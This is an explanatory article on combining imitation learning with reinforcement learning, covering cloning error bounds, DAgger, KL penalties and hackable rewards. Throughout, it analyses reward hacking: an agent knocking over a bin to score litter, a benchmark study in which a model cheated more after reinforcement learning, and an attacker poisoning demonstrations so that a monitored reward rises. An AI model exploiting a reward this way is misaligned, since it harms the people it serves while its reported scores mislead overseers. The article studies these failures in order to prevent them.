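# Learning from an expert and a reward function together: what each method assumes and how it can be exploited

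## An agent with an expert to copy and a reward to maximise

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two standard ways of training a machine to make a series of decisions. In imitation learning, the machine copies someone who already does the task. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions and shifts towards those that receive a high numerical score. Developers often want to use both. *Dilemmas in Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, 2024) explains that when a learner has both a teacher and a score, copying makes the search for good behaviour much simpler, but a mediocre teacher limits how good the learner can get. The score may also be wrong, and a learner that stops copying its teacher to maximise a wrong score can end up doing something the teacher would hardly ever have done.

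### States, actions and return

The learner is an *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

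A run lasts H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run. The policy and the environment usually both involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many runs. Tasks without a fixed end also need a discount factor, which shrinks rewards more the further away they are. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a factor of 0.99 per step makes a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away worth 0.86 now.

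Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent generally doesn't know the environment's probabilities beforehand, so it has to explore, which can be expensive or dangerous on a physical robot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives that as one reason for using imitation. Another is that good reward functions are hard to design, and an optimiser can accidentally exploit a bad one.

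In imitation learning, the learner sees what the expert did but never observes the reward function. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, still measure success by that reward function. They define the learner's *regret* as the amount by which its expected return falls short of the expert's. They also stress that the expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal, so "expert" means only the person or system whose behaviour the agent can observe or query. Real experts can even find fault with their own demonstrations, as in a study mentioned in the Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning*, where people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards thought they had driven too aggressively.

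An agent with both signals acts in the environment, sees rewards, and can consult the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting "RL with expert advice". Many practical systems have something weaker, such as a reward and a file of old demonstrations.

### What the expert provides

*Demonstrations* are recorded situations and the actions the expert took in them. An agent that has only these recordings cannot obtain the expert's action for a situation the expert never encountered.

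An expert who answers questions can fill those gaps, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes several ways to arrange this. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. Labelling every state is a lot of work for the expert, so ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask for help only in novel states, where several versions of its policy disagree, and risky states, where its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the human, who takes over when the robot is struggling. A robot that relies on its own estimates to decide when to ask will not ask when those estimates are wrong, which may be when it most needs help.

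If the expert is a program, the agent may have access to the probability of every action the expert might have taken, which is more informative than the actions alone. Large language models often learn from other language models in this way. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) distinguishes a student that can match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens from one that has only the teacher's finished text, and notes that many commercial models do not expose the probabilities. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) uses this difference in an experiment with two students. One learns to predict the tokens of recorded teacher answers that have passed a check. The other learns from the teacher's full distribution at points in text that the student itself has written. Both are then trained with reinforcement learning.

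Designers cannot directly observe the probabilities with which a human expert chooses actions. A hospital can record what a surgeon did, but not the one-in-a-hundred chance that she would have done something else. Designers who need these probabilities have to estimate them by training a model on demonstrations, so they rely on what *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls "a mere approximation of a trusted policy". The *base policy* is the policy the agent has to stay close to, whether it is the expert's own or a learned copy.

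### Where the reward comes from

Sometimes the reward matches the goal exactly, as when a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

More often a designer writes down a reward that seems close enough to what they want. The Stanford notes give the example of a robot that earns a reward for each piece of litter it collects, and may find that it can throw litter back on the ground and pick it up again. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more serious example, a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed. This is sensible among ordinary drivers, since faster traffic does go with shorter commutes. Problems start only when an optimiser finds ways of driving that no ordinary driver would use.

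The designers can also have the machine learn the reward. People say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and a model learns to assign scores that agree with their choices. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such judgements to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. A different set of course notes, also titled *Imitation Learning*, describes this case.

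Language-model training now uses both learned and written rewards. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the score for an answer as coming from either a learned reward model or a verifier, which is a program that checks the answer. How exact a verifier is depends on what it checks. One that runs software tests can determine exactly whether code passes those tests, but code can pass them and still not work.

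### True performance

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, has a simple way of writing down the gap between the score and the goal. Let U be the *explicit reward*, the score the designers wrote down or trained. Let I be the *hidden reward*, whatever they care about but left out. *True performance* is the sum:

V = U + I

A negative I is a *hidden loss*. The agent receives U and never sees I.

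The equation alone assumes nothing, because one can define I as the difference between any goal and any score. Restricting I gives the equation content, and in Carey's framework the restriction comes from the demonstrations. A teacher may leave things out of the instructions, provided the teacher's own behaviour accounts for them.

Take an agent that chooses once among four actions, so that H = 1.

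| Action | Expert's probability | Explicit reward U | Hidden reward I | True performance V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 10 | −50 | −40 |

For example, suppose U is the number of pieces of litter collected. The first three actions are routes through a park. In the fourth, the collector knocks over a full bin and picks up ten pieces from the mess, leaving damage that does not affect the reward. The human expert does this by accident about one time in a hundred.

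A pure reward maximiser picks action 4 every time. It gets U = 10 and V = −40.

A pure imitator reproduces the expert's probabilities. Its expected explicit reward is 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.57, and its expected hidden loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so V = 1.07. This is much better than −40 but well below the 3 that action 3 would give. The reason to combine the two signals is to try to close that gap.

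U and V are identical on the three common actions, so a designer who compares the reward with the expert's ordinary behaviour will find nothing wrong with it. The designer may never see the exception, action 4, because there is a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance that it doesn't appear in 100 independent demonstrations. Someone who knows the expert's actual probabilities at least knows that action 4 exists.

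The same table works for longer tasks. Carey treats each complete policy as a single "action" and defines U and I over the whole run, so the four rows could also be four ways of spending a working day.

### What makes a method exploitable

A method is *exploitable* if it permits or favours a policy that scores well on the method's signals but whose true performance is bad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "exploitability" in the different, game-theoretic sense of what an opponent can gain by playing the best response to a strategy. Here, the signals can include similarity to the demonstrations as well as rewards, since a policy can closely resemble the expert and still be bad.

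Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires that optimising the reward leaves true performance lower than the base policy's. This example meets that condition, since the base policy scores 1.07 and the maximiser scores −40. It does not meet their other requirement, that U and V correlate positively over the expert's behaviour, because the single disastrous action lowers the correlation to about −0.69. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter test that does not depend on the expert. It calls a reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower expected true performance. This U fails, because moving from action 3 to action 4 raises U from 3 to 10 and lowers V from 3 to −40. Almost every U would fail, since the paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions can pass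 only if one of them is constant. The test is useful for showing that no imperfect reward is safe under every kind of optimisation, but it cannot distinguish tolerable rewards from dreadful ones.

It also matters who or what is doing the exploiting, since a defence against one exploiter may do little against another.

The agent's own optimisation is the most familiar, and it involves no ill will. The maximiser picks action 4 because 10 is the largest number in the column, and would do the same if I were zero. The result is usually called *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent gains explicit reward in a way that lowers true performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, reports that on a benchmark that offers chances to cheat, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey treats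 this as suggestive, which seems right for one model family under one protocol, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if optimising a score teaches a model to look for loopholes.

A worst-case choice of hidden reward is a device for proving guarantees. After the agent commits to a strategy, an imaginary adversary picks the hidden reward I that makes V as low as possible while remaining compatible with what the designers know. Carey looks for the strategy that does best against this adversary. Suppose the designers know only that hidden rewards are never positive and that the expert's expected hidden loss is at most 0.5. If the agent always takes action 3, the adversary can assign the whole loss to that action. The expert takes action 3 only 9% of the time, so the loss can be as large as 0.5 ÷ 0.09 = 5.56, and V drops to −2.56. In the table, action 3 has no hidden loss, so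 V is 3 in this park, but before seeing the last two columns the designers could guarantee only that V would be at least −2.56.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to judging misaligned AI by a malicious worst case. Their adversary is more extreme than Carey's because it knows what people want and pursues the opposite. They point out that people usually fear an agent that pursues some other goal and does harm as a by-product, much as people who cut down a rainforest are not trying to hurt the animals in it. That is terrible for the animals but not as bad as deliberate torture. They propose to measure harm partly against what would have happened with no agent at all. If leaving the litter alone is worth 0, the imitator at 1.07 does some good and the maximiser does a lot of damage. Their objection is weaker when the worst case is used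 in a proof, because a guarantee that holds for every compatible I also holds for the actual one. However, such a guarantee may require caution that turns out to be unnecessary.

The remaining exploiter is a third party, an actual adversary who can corrupt the demonstrations or the judgements behind a learned reward. Suppose the file holds 1,000 honest demonstrations in the expert's proportions, ten of them of action 4, and an attacker adds 100 more of action 4, raising that action's share of the file from 1% to 10%. An imitator that copies the file faithfully now has V = −2.66, but its explicit reward has risen from 1.57 to 2.34, so anyone monitoring that reward would conclude that the new data had helped.

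### Measuring distance from the expert

Several ways of combining the signals limit how far the agent may move from the base policy, and for that they need a measure of distance. The common choice is *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how easily an observer could tell one policy's behaviour from another's. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

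with the sum running over the actions, as in the derivations of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, logarithms to base 2 in bits.

The imitator with the corrupted file is a convenient example because only two outcomes matter, action 4 and anything else. The expert takes action 4 with probability 0.01 and any other action with probability 0.99. For the imitator, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90.

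- Action 4 contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 0.230.
- Anything else contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.086.

The total is 0.144 nats (0.21 bits), which is how much evidence each of the imitator's actions gives an observer, on average, that it is not the expert. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or about 32 actions. The pure reward maximiser takes action 4 every time, so its divergence is ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.6 nats, and a single action provides the same evidence.

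Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If π ever takes an action that π₀ never takes, the divergence is infinite. The divergence also depends on the order of the arguments. Measured from the expert to the imitator, it is 0.071 nats for the same pair. A small divergence can accompany a large loss, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities and not on how bad an action is. Here, V fell from 1.07 to −2.66 with a divergence of 0.144 nats.

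Methods that use both signals differ mainly in the access to the expert they require and in how good the reward has to be.

| Method | What the agent does | Access to the expert | What the reward has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement | Copies first, then maximises U from that starting point | Demonstrations | Right |
| Quantilizing | Samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's actions | Demonstrations or action probabilities | Incomplete, with hidden losses that are small on average under the expert |
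| KL penalty | Maximises U minus a charge for divergence from the base policy | Action probabilities | Reliable near the base policy |
| KL penalty with a learned copy | Does the same, with a model of the expert as base policy | Enough demonstrations to train the copy | Reliable wherever the copy is loose |
| Asking a mentor | Hands some choices to the expert while still learning | An expert on call | Right, though some mistakes may be permanent |
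| Inferring the goal | Treats U and the expert's behaviour as evidence about V | Demonstrations or answers to queries | Informative, possibly wrong |

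## What copying alone and reward alone each assume

### Behavioural cloning

*Behavioural cloning* turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem. The designers train a model on demonstrations from n runs of the task to predict the expert's action from the state. The model then performs the task by taking the action it predicts in the current state, receiving the next state, and repeating the process.

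During training, every state the model sees comes from the expert's runs, but once the model acts on its own, the states depend on its earlier actions. If a car drifts towards the kerb, the model gets a view of the road that a careful driver never recorded. Its prediction there may be poor, which can take the car further off course. *Physical AI* therefore warns that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in use.

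To estimate the size of the problem, suppose that in states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step, and that it can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the expert would also have reached, so the error rate ε applies. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε.
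2. After the first mistake, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covers, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case it loses 1 on that step and on every step that remains.
3. A first mistake at step t therefore costs at most H − t + 1.

Adding this up over all the steps gives

ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the horizon. If ε is only an average over the run and the mistakes cluster at the first step, the cost can reach εH². This is the bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take from earlier work.

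With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a tenth of the maximum possible loss. The expected loss reaches 10 when the learner has a one-in-ten chance of getting the first action wrong and that mistake loses all 100 steps. Less contrived problems come fairly close. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which each output feeds into the next, and their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for these numbers, compared with the 0.1 we would expect from the training error alone.

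### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger deals with this by having the expert label the states the learner reaches. It starts from a policy cloned from the demonstrations. After many rounds of labelling and retraining, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, because a barely trained policy reaches states that a better one never would.

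Let ε now be the error rate in the learner's own states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner acts for the first part of a run and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner errs on that step. This happens with probability ε on average, and each error adds at most u. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner takes H such moves, so the extra cost is at most uεH.

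If u = 1, the example gives 1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, against 10 for cloning. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant to cover the finite number of training rounds, but the constant does not grow with H.)

The improvement depends on u. If the expert can steer the car back into its lane within a few steps, u is small however long the drive is. On a mountain road with no barrier, one wrong turn of the wheel can mean failure for the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as H, and the bound goes back to 10. The comparison is also a little too favorable to DAgger, because its ε is measured on the learner's own states, which may be stranger than the expert's and harder to predict well in. DAgger also needs an expert who is available and can say what they would do in situations they would never have got into.

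### Counting whole runs

For more than a decade, the standard argument for letting a learner query an expert during training was that its error can grow as εH² with cloning but only as εH with queries, where ε is the error rate per step and H is the number of steps. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of this gap came from how researchers had scored and analysed cloning.

The older analysis counts wrong predictions, whereas Foster and colleagues analyse *log loss*, which is log(1/π(a)) when the expert takes an action a to which the learner gave probability π(a). In natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the learner gave the expert's action a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Language models are already trained to minimise this loss. The probabilities of the actions in a run multiply, so minimising the sum of their losses maximises the probability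 that the learner gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and let p be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. A run with no departure loses no reward, and a run with a departure loses at most R, the maximum reward for a run. So the regret is at most pR. The value of p is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both see the same states up to the first departure. The learner's behaviour in unfamiliar states, which caused all the difficulty in the first calculation, therefore doesn't affect this bound.

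With log loss, p shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of demonstrations grows. The older analysis showed only that the error *per step*, ε, shrinks at that rate. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to bring ε in the older analysis, or p in the newer one, down to 0.001. For a 100-step run with rewards of up to 1 per step, the older analysis bounds the regret of cloning by 0.001 × 100² = 10 and the newer one by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. If the whole run earns at most 1, as on a pass-or-fail task, the newer bound does not depend on the horizon. The εH² bound still holds when only ε is known.

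In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the regret of cloned policies did not grow significantly with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings needing a more complex network.

This result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Otherwise, the number of things to learn grows with H and the quadratic dependence on H returns. If the expert acts partly at random, halving the bound takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and in the worst case the number needed grows with H² again. This matters for human experts, who are rarely consistent, like the litter collector in the park who knocks over a bin one time in a hundred.

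The third condition is the most demanding. The expert's policy has to be one that the learner could represent exactly.

### Experts the learner cannot match

Continuous actions break this condition because a learner choosing a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off, whereas one choosing between two buttons can press the same one as the expert. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), these errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where the effect of a small disturbance quickly dies away by itself.

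The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, and the expert's policy for one system makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. When they simulated a system of this kind, doing nothing, and even acting at random, eventually did better than all of the learned policies. Committing to four or eight actions at a time helped a good deal, which may partly explain why this practice is popular in robotics. Demonstrations that cover enough different states also avoid the problem.

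A learner can also be less capable than the expert, like a small language model trained to copy a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure how far a learner's distribution over whole runs is from the expert's, and compare it with the best the learner could have done. They construct problems where the best available policy is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert and cloning with log loss ends up at a squared distance of order ε²H, where H is the number of steps in a run. If the best policy is at 0.001, cloning can end up at around 0.1 on a hundred-step run. In the worst case cloning learns nothing useful, because log loss puts an unlimited penalty on giving zero probability to something the expert did, and the learner may do badly on everything else to avoid it.

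Adjusting the loss removes the worst case but not the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that adds up a loss step by step incurs this factor, including methods that query the expert interactively. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but extracting that information appears to be hard. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that even for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the growth with H.

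*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of mismatch is normal in practice. Humanoid robots do not have human bodies, and even robots of the same model differ after some wear. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point. Since such a learner has to make some mistakes, it should aim for ones that do little harm. Demonstrations do not show which mistakes those are, so the learner has to find out by acting.

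Viano and colleagues made this more precise in July 2026 by asking what happens if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent the expert's *value function*, which gives the expected total reward of taking an action in a state and letting the expert carry on from there. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if a litter collector chooses between two equally good routes according to her mood, a model of her policy has to predict her mood, but a model of her value function only has to give both routes the same value.

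The OVI algorithm learns the task one step at a time. The learner acts up to a given step, and the expert labels the states it has reached. OVI then searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that scores the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, and shifts the learner towards actions that candidate scores highly. It repeats this until no candidate scores the expert's actions much higher than the learner's. If the expert's real value function is in the set, the learner must by then be getting about as much reward as the expert.

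Viano and colleagues prove that without interaction, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states, even for a two-step task with only two candidate value functions. Knowing the reward function is not enough either, even with queries, because it identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them. In tests on four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did well even with 2.

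So asking the expert does help, though the main benefit may depend less on the horizon than people used to think. But OVI doesn't ensure that the learner behaves like the expert. In one test, its return caught up with the expert's while its behaviour stayed as different from the expert's as before. This is harmless if the right value function is among the candidates. If the only candidate in the park were the explicit reward U, a learner that knocked over the bin every time would count as at least as good as the expert, since it scores 10 and the expert averages 1.57.

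### Experts who know more than the learner

A learner that perfectly copies the expert's observable behaviour can still fail if the expert acts on information the learner doesn't have. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) show this in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* by adapting a classic puzzle. There is gold behind one door (a reward of 10) and a tiger behind the other (a reward of −100). An agent can listen first to find out where the tiger is, which gives a reward of −1.

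The expert already knows which door hides the gold, so she opens it without listening first. Across many demonstrations she opens each door half the time. A learner that cannot see what she knows will conclude that she picks at random. Ignoring discounting, copying her then earns an average of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, while listening and then choosing correctly earns 10 − 1 = 9. More demonstrations do not help, because none of them include listening. Vuorio and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which people pick fruit partly by touch and a robot without touch copies them. The robot ought to turn doubtful fruit around to see the other side, which the people never had to do.

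Sometimes the learner can work out the missing information as it goes, but cloning handles this badly. Suppose one of five levers is right for the whole session. The expert knows which one and pulls it 90% of the time, and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After every pull, a light indicates right or wrong, but it is misleading 20% of the time. The learner has to start with a guess, so suppose it pulls lever 3 and the light indicates "wrong".

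That signal is four times as likely if some other particular lever is right (0.8 against 0.2), so the learner should try another lever. But the learner has trained only on the expert's records, where a pull of lever 3 favours lever 3 by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36. If it treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the odds are 36/4 = 9 to 1 in favour of lever 3. It then pulls lever 3 again, which adds more false evidence.

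Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some of their simulations with five levers, the cloned policy repeated its first guess and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. Small changes in the noise could determine whether this happened. Learners that trained on their own histories matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues note that engineers have also seen latching in self-driving cars that kept braking because they had been braking a moment earlier.

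A learner can therefore use its history to make up for part of what it cannot see, as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also finds. Designers who can draw a diagram of what causes what can use a criterion from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) to check in advance whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough for imitation. Designers who train the expert themselves can also change how they train it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, for simulated walking robots, an expert trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy than one trained for the exact task.

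The same problem arises with language models when a teacher model is given the worked solution and the student is not. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that in answers of more than 1,024 tokens, the mismatch between teacher and student increased substantially over the last 40% of the text. It also found that giving the teacher the full solution instead of part of it helped most at 256 to 512 tokens and did harm at greater lengths.

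### The expert's skill as a ceiling

All the imitation bounds above compare the learner with the expert, so a perfect score means doing as well as the expert. In the park, the expert's value is V = 1.07, and more demonstrations bring a cloned policy closer to that value, never to the 3 that action 3 would earn. The 1.07 includes the expert's accidents, and a learner that always took her most common route would avoid them but earn only 1.

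Rewriting copying as a reward does not make it safer. In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek (2021) studies a scheme that gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does something that appears in the demonstrations and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. He proves that this recovers the expert's performance if the expert is deterministic and there is enough data. The scheme fails for an expert who acts at random, because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that isn't random. In the park, 1,000 demonstrations would almost certainly include the knocked-over bin, so all four actions would earn a reward of 1. An agent could then knock over the bin every time and get a perfect imitation score, with V = −40.

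### Searching for the reward

A pure reward maximiser has no expert to hold it back. It also has no expert to show it where the reward is.

For example, an agent might have to open a lock with two buttons by entering the right sequence of 20 presses. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so random pressing opens the lock about once in a million tries. Every failed attempt earns the same 0, so the agent can't tell which attempts were nearly right. Even an agent that never repeated a failed sequence would need about half a million attempts on average. Each extra press doubles the number of possible sequences, and so roughly doubles the average number of attempts needed.

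With one demonstration to copy, the learner can open the lock at once. Even if it gets each of the 20 presses wrong with probability ε = 0.001, it succeeds 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98% of the time. This is why demonstrations also help agents that go on to maximise reward. In the park, by contrast, the demonstrations limited the learner.

The form of the reward also matters a lot. If the lock clicked after each correct press, every failed attempt would reveal one more press of the combination, and the agent would open the lock within 21 attempts. Designers often add intermediate rewards like this to speed up learning, but each one is another thing they can get wrong. The robot that drops litter so it can pick it up again is exploiting an intermediate reward.

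Real tasks lie somewhere between the two locks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the worst case as a tree of choices in which the agent may have to try every path to find one reward. *Physical AI* reports a comparison in which learners using recorded human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not.

### Heaven or Hell

With the lock, the agent can fail a million times and try again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which it can't. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which.

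Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability p. Its chance of ending up in Hell is p if the first action leads there, and 1 − p if the second does. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so every agent has at least an even chance of ending up in Hell in one of the two worlds. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, the agent's expected regret in that world is at least H/2. A cleverer algorithm can't help, because the two worlds look identical until it is too late. Adding an option to stand still doesn't help either, because an agent that stands still gives up Heaven and would have to know beforehand that standing still was safe.

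No learner can guarantee both safety and good performance in an unknown environment that may contain traps. This is a stronger objection to pure reinforcement learning than the amount of exploration it needs, because no amount of time or computing power removes it. The usual guarantees rely on assumptions that remove traps or ignore their effects. Some researchers reset the agent periodically, and others assume that every state is reachable from every other. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious method, which is to compare the agent only with what was still achievable from the states it reached. By that measure, an agent caught in a trap counts as fully successful if no action available there would lead to a better result.

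The remaining options are to give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe, or to let it ask a mentor. A single demonstration from someone who knows the way to Heaven would also solve this puzzle. But copying doesn't protect against traps in general. In a corridor with 100 such choices in a row, an imitator with ε = 0.001 has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of ending up in Hell. DAgger's bound is also weak here, because one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, which makes u as large as H.

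### A reward that has to be right everywhere

An agent that explores well in a forgiving environment still depends on its reward being accurate. Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if even one change of policy can raise the reward while lowering true performance.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, this reward is unhackable, because any change that raises it gains at least one counted room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner never ends up worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

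The reward that counts two rooms looked safe, but it is hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The reward gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but to the owner they are worth 1 and 1.9.

The same thing happens with almost any reward once the agent may act at random. The only exceptions are constant rewards and rewards that rank every policy exactly as true performance does. In the basic argument, which applies to any pair of rewards, the agent chooses between the best policy and the worst policy by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run. For any given policy, some weight makes this mixture score the same as that policy on the first reward, and some weight does so on the second. If the two weights differ, a mixture halfway between them beats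 the given policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. For the pair to be unhackable, the weights must therefore agree for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A more technical argument extends this to policies that randomise afresh at every step.

Restricting the policies can help, but the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the explicit reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction, which is all the proof requires. A finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, always has some nontrivial unhackable pairs, but the designers' pair may not be one of them. In the park, U is hackable even over the four deterministic choices, because of action 4. Without action 4, U and V are identical, so U can't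 be hacked. Whether a restriction helps therefore depends on which policies it removes, and the designers can't tell from the reward alone which ones to remove.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a reward as hackable if some behaviour scores badly on it but is very good in reality, even if an agent is unlikely to learn that behaviour. A hackable reward may therefore never cause trouble in practice. Still, in experiments by Pan and colleagues that the paper cites, imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases, true performance rose with the explicit reward for a while and then collapsed, so early improvement is weak evidence that a reward is safe to keep maximising.

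The assumptions of the two methods compare as follows.

| Assumption about | Copying alone | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Skilled enough to be worth matching, acts on information the learner has or can work out, and follows a policy the learner can represent | No expert needed |
| Reward | None needed for training | Ranks policies as true performance does, at least among those the optimiser can reach |
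| Environment | Mistakes are rare or recoverable; with continuous actions, small differences do not grow | The agent can recover from any failure, and rewards are frequent enough to find |
| Data | Enough honest demonstrations, covering the states the learner will meet, or an expert who can label new ones | Enough trials to find good behaviour, possibly millions |

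## Using demonstrations to speed up learning when the reward is right

Suppose the explicit reward leaves nothing out, so that the hidden reward I is zero and V = U. Maximising U then does no harm, and the remaining difficulty is finding good behaviour in a reasonable time. An expert can help, as with the 20-press lock, but a learner that only copies can't do better than the expert. The methods below therefore use the expert to get close to good behaviour and the reward to improve on it.

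### Imitating first and reinforcing afterwards

The simplest plan is to copy the expert for a while and then learn from the reward. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version of this called LOKI. It needs a reward and an expert that can say what to do in any state. In practice, the expert is usually a program. For the first K updates, the learner acts, consults the expert about the states it reached, and changes its policy to reduce the KL divergence between the expert's policy and its own. It then stops using the expert and switches to *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the policy usually gets.

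LOKI picks K at random because the theory of imitation by querying guarantees only that the learner's successive policies are about as good as the expert on average. Any one of them may be worse than the one before. Stopping at a random update turns this into a guarantee about the policy the learner has when it switches. Later policies tend to be better, so LOKI favours late stopping points. With the setting used in the experiments, it is eight times as likely to stop at update 20 as at update 10.

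After the switch, the learner does almost as well as if it had started policy gradient from the expert's own policy. It improves until no small change to the policy helps, but a better policy may still exist.

Cheng and colleagues made a mediocre expert for their tests by stopping an ordinary reinforcement-learning run early, after 100 iterations in the case of a simulated two-legged walker. A learner that only imitated matched this expert in about 15 iterations but never surpassed it. LOKI improved just as fast, surpassed the expert, and ended up performing as well as a learner that had started from the expert's own network.

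### Adding demonstrations to the replay data or the loss

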